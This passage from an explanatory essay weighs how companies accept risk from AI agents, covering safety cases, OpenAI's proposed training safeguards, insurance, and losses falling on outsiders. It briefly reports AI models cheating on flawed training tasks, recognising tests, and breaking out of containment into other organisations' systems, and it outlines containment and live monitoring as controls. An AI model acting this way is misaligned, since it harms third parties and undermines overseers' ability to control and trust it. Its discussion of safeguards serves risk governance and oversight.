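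Most coding agents are probably not high-risk systems in this sense, and the Act is about health, safety and fundamental rights, so it wouldn't apply to the web-shop company's own losses. But a requirement to judge each hazard separately would be useful there too, because a manager could not then hide boundary failures in an average of $69,000.

AI developers also keep records of how they accept risk from their models. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, which describe the threats it sees, its safeguards and its view of the overall risk. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees these decisions. A customer can learn about a model from these records, but they can't show whether the web-shop company has given its agent the wrong key.

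### Safety cases

A safety case is a more demanding record. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from safety-critical industries. In 2024, AISI adopted a similar definition for AI that also covers training. A safety case starts with a claim, divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each one.

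For the web-shop agent, the main claim might be that it will not disclose customer records. One supporting claim could be that no process in the sandbox can read the records, backed by a test on the actual machine. Another could be that the cloud credential gives no access to them, backed by the hosting provider's access rules. A reviewer can dispute a specific claim, which is much harder with a general assurance that the agent is safe.

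In its 2024 sketches of safety cases, Anthropic wrote that mathematically guaranteeing an AI system's safety in the real world is probably infeasible. It asked instead for a clear argument that others can check, ideally with an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. For agents, the evidence for such a limit would have to include failure rates that nobody has yet measured well.

OpenAI proposed safety cases for training its most advanced models on 29 September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the proposal covers only reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. It has three parts:

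- Alignment training should avoid rewarding models for cheating. Developers would check the training tasks for flaws, penalise models that exploit them, and track how often models recognise that they are being tested.
- Containment should undergo repeated attacks by recent versions of the model in training. The attacks should also cover every service the model could reach, which would have included the package server in July.
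- Monitoring should run live and catch as many harmful actions as possible. An urgent alert would go to a person on call and automatically pause the run.

*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI also proposed letting any one of several senior managers, including the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, veto a training run. The managers in charge of a run would answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews. This should make people less likely to assume that somebody else had checked.

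OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says they are difficult to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. But by November, it required every research job in which a model acts as an agent to be linked to an approved safety case, and it was citing safety cases among the requirements that slow its releases.

A safety review at one stage of a model's life doesn't settle whether the model is safe at the next. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is least sure how a model will behave. Once the model is in use and has wider access, the company relies more on alignment and product controls. A safety case for a training run with no internet connection is therefore weak evidence that a coding agent on a developer's laptop is safe.

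The AI blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the proposal but doubts that carrying it out in full would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of his worries is that it relies on listing risks. This is a weakness because a reviewer can check the argument for every listed risk and still approve a system that fails in a way nobody listed. Attacks by recent models help a little, since they may find routes the proposal's authors had not considered.

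The proposed approvers also all work for the company that wants the training run to go ahead. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, among them METR and Apollo Research, partly to complement its safety cases. Under Apollo's terms, as thezvi describes them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish information based on conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. thezvi considers the assessors well chosen but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

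### Insurance

Insurance would be the usual way to transfer a rare, very large loss, but a policy may cover less than the customer expects. Suppose the web-shop company's policy pays for losses above $50,000, up to a maximum payment of $500,000. The company would pay for all contained failures itself. After a $1,000,000 boundary failure, the insurer would pay $500,000 and the company would have to pay the other $500,000, which is still more than its reserve.

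Some insurance policies may not pay at all. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance from January 2026. Cyber insurance may cover a data breach that involves an agent, but if the policy covers only unauthorised access, the insurer could argue that an agent using a valid credential was authorised. A company would be wise to ask about this before relying on the policy.

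Like everyone else, insurers lack failure rates, and they also worry about many customers claiming at once. One flaw in a popular agent could affect thousands of policyholders in the same week, much as one testing company's mistake affected several AI developers. An insurer that required a sandbox, restricted credentials and tested backups before offering cover could encourage better practice. It could also charge for controls that don't reduce losses much, because it has few past claims from which to judge which ones do.

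### Losses that fall on outsiders

The main objection is that the people who accept the risk often do not bear the loss. OpenAI decided to run the tests that led to the breach, and Hugging Face had no say. NIST's definition allows for this, since the official who authorises a system accepts risk on behalf of other organisations and the public. But that official works for a government accountable to voters, while a company's managers answer mainly to its owners.

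The objection also has an economic side, because the company may not bear the full loss from a failure. Suppose that when the web-shop agent's boundary fails, $700,000 of the $1,000,000 loss falls on customers whose records leak, and the company bears the other $300,000. The company's expected loss per failure is then $34,000, less than half of the $69,000 total. A better boundary that kept the loss from every failure to $20,000 would save $49,000 per failure overall, but only $14,000 of that would go to the company. If the boundary cost $30,000 per failure, it would be worth buying for society as a whole, but the company would lose money on it.

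thezvi quotes a version of the objection by Sean Heelan, aimed at OpenAI's training. Heelan thinks the company starts from the position that its training must go ahead and then tries to minimise incidents. He argues that outsiders are entitled to expect a guarantee that it will not interfere with their systems, and that if such a guarantee is hard to combine with good training, that is the developer's problem.

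David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches before he resigned, argues that releasing systems and learning from the problems "guarantees periodic failures", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with enough redundancy that one person's mistake can't cause a catastrophe.

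thezvi's own reply to Heelan is that some expected damage is acceptable if it stays well within the company's ability to pay and the company does pay. He thinks the situation is very different if the damage has no such limit. This seems right for a broken server or a week of lost work. It is less satisfactory for leaked medical records, which money can't make private again. Compensation also requires the victim to know what happened, and two of the organisations that Claude broke into had not noticed until Anthropic told them.

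Another reply is that hardly any useful activity could go ahead if everybody it might harm had to agree first. People accept this about lorries and power stations, but under public rules on licences, inspections and liability, so the comparison also supports similar rules for agents. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) calls on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. Florida's attorney general has tried a faster route, asking a court to halt ChatGPT's development until there are safeguards approved by a third party.

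Rules of this kind would let a legislature or a court decide how much risk outsiders should bear, although companies that sell agents would still hold most of the evidence and would probably help draft the rules. Developers can also act before any law requires it. OpenAI now says the responsible approach is to train its most advanced models without live internet access, which is close to what Heelan asks for during training. But the web-shop agent can't do its job without the registry.
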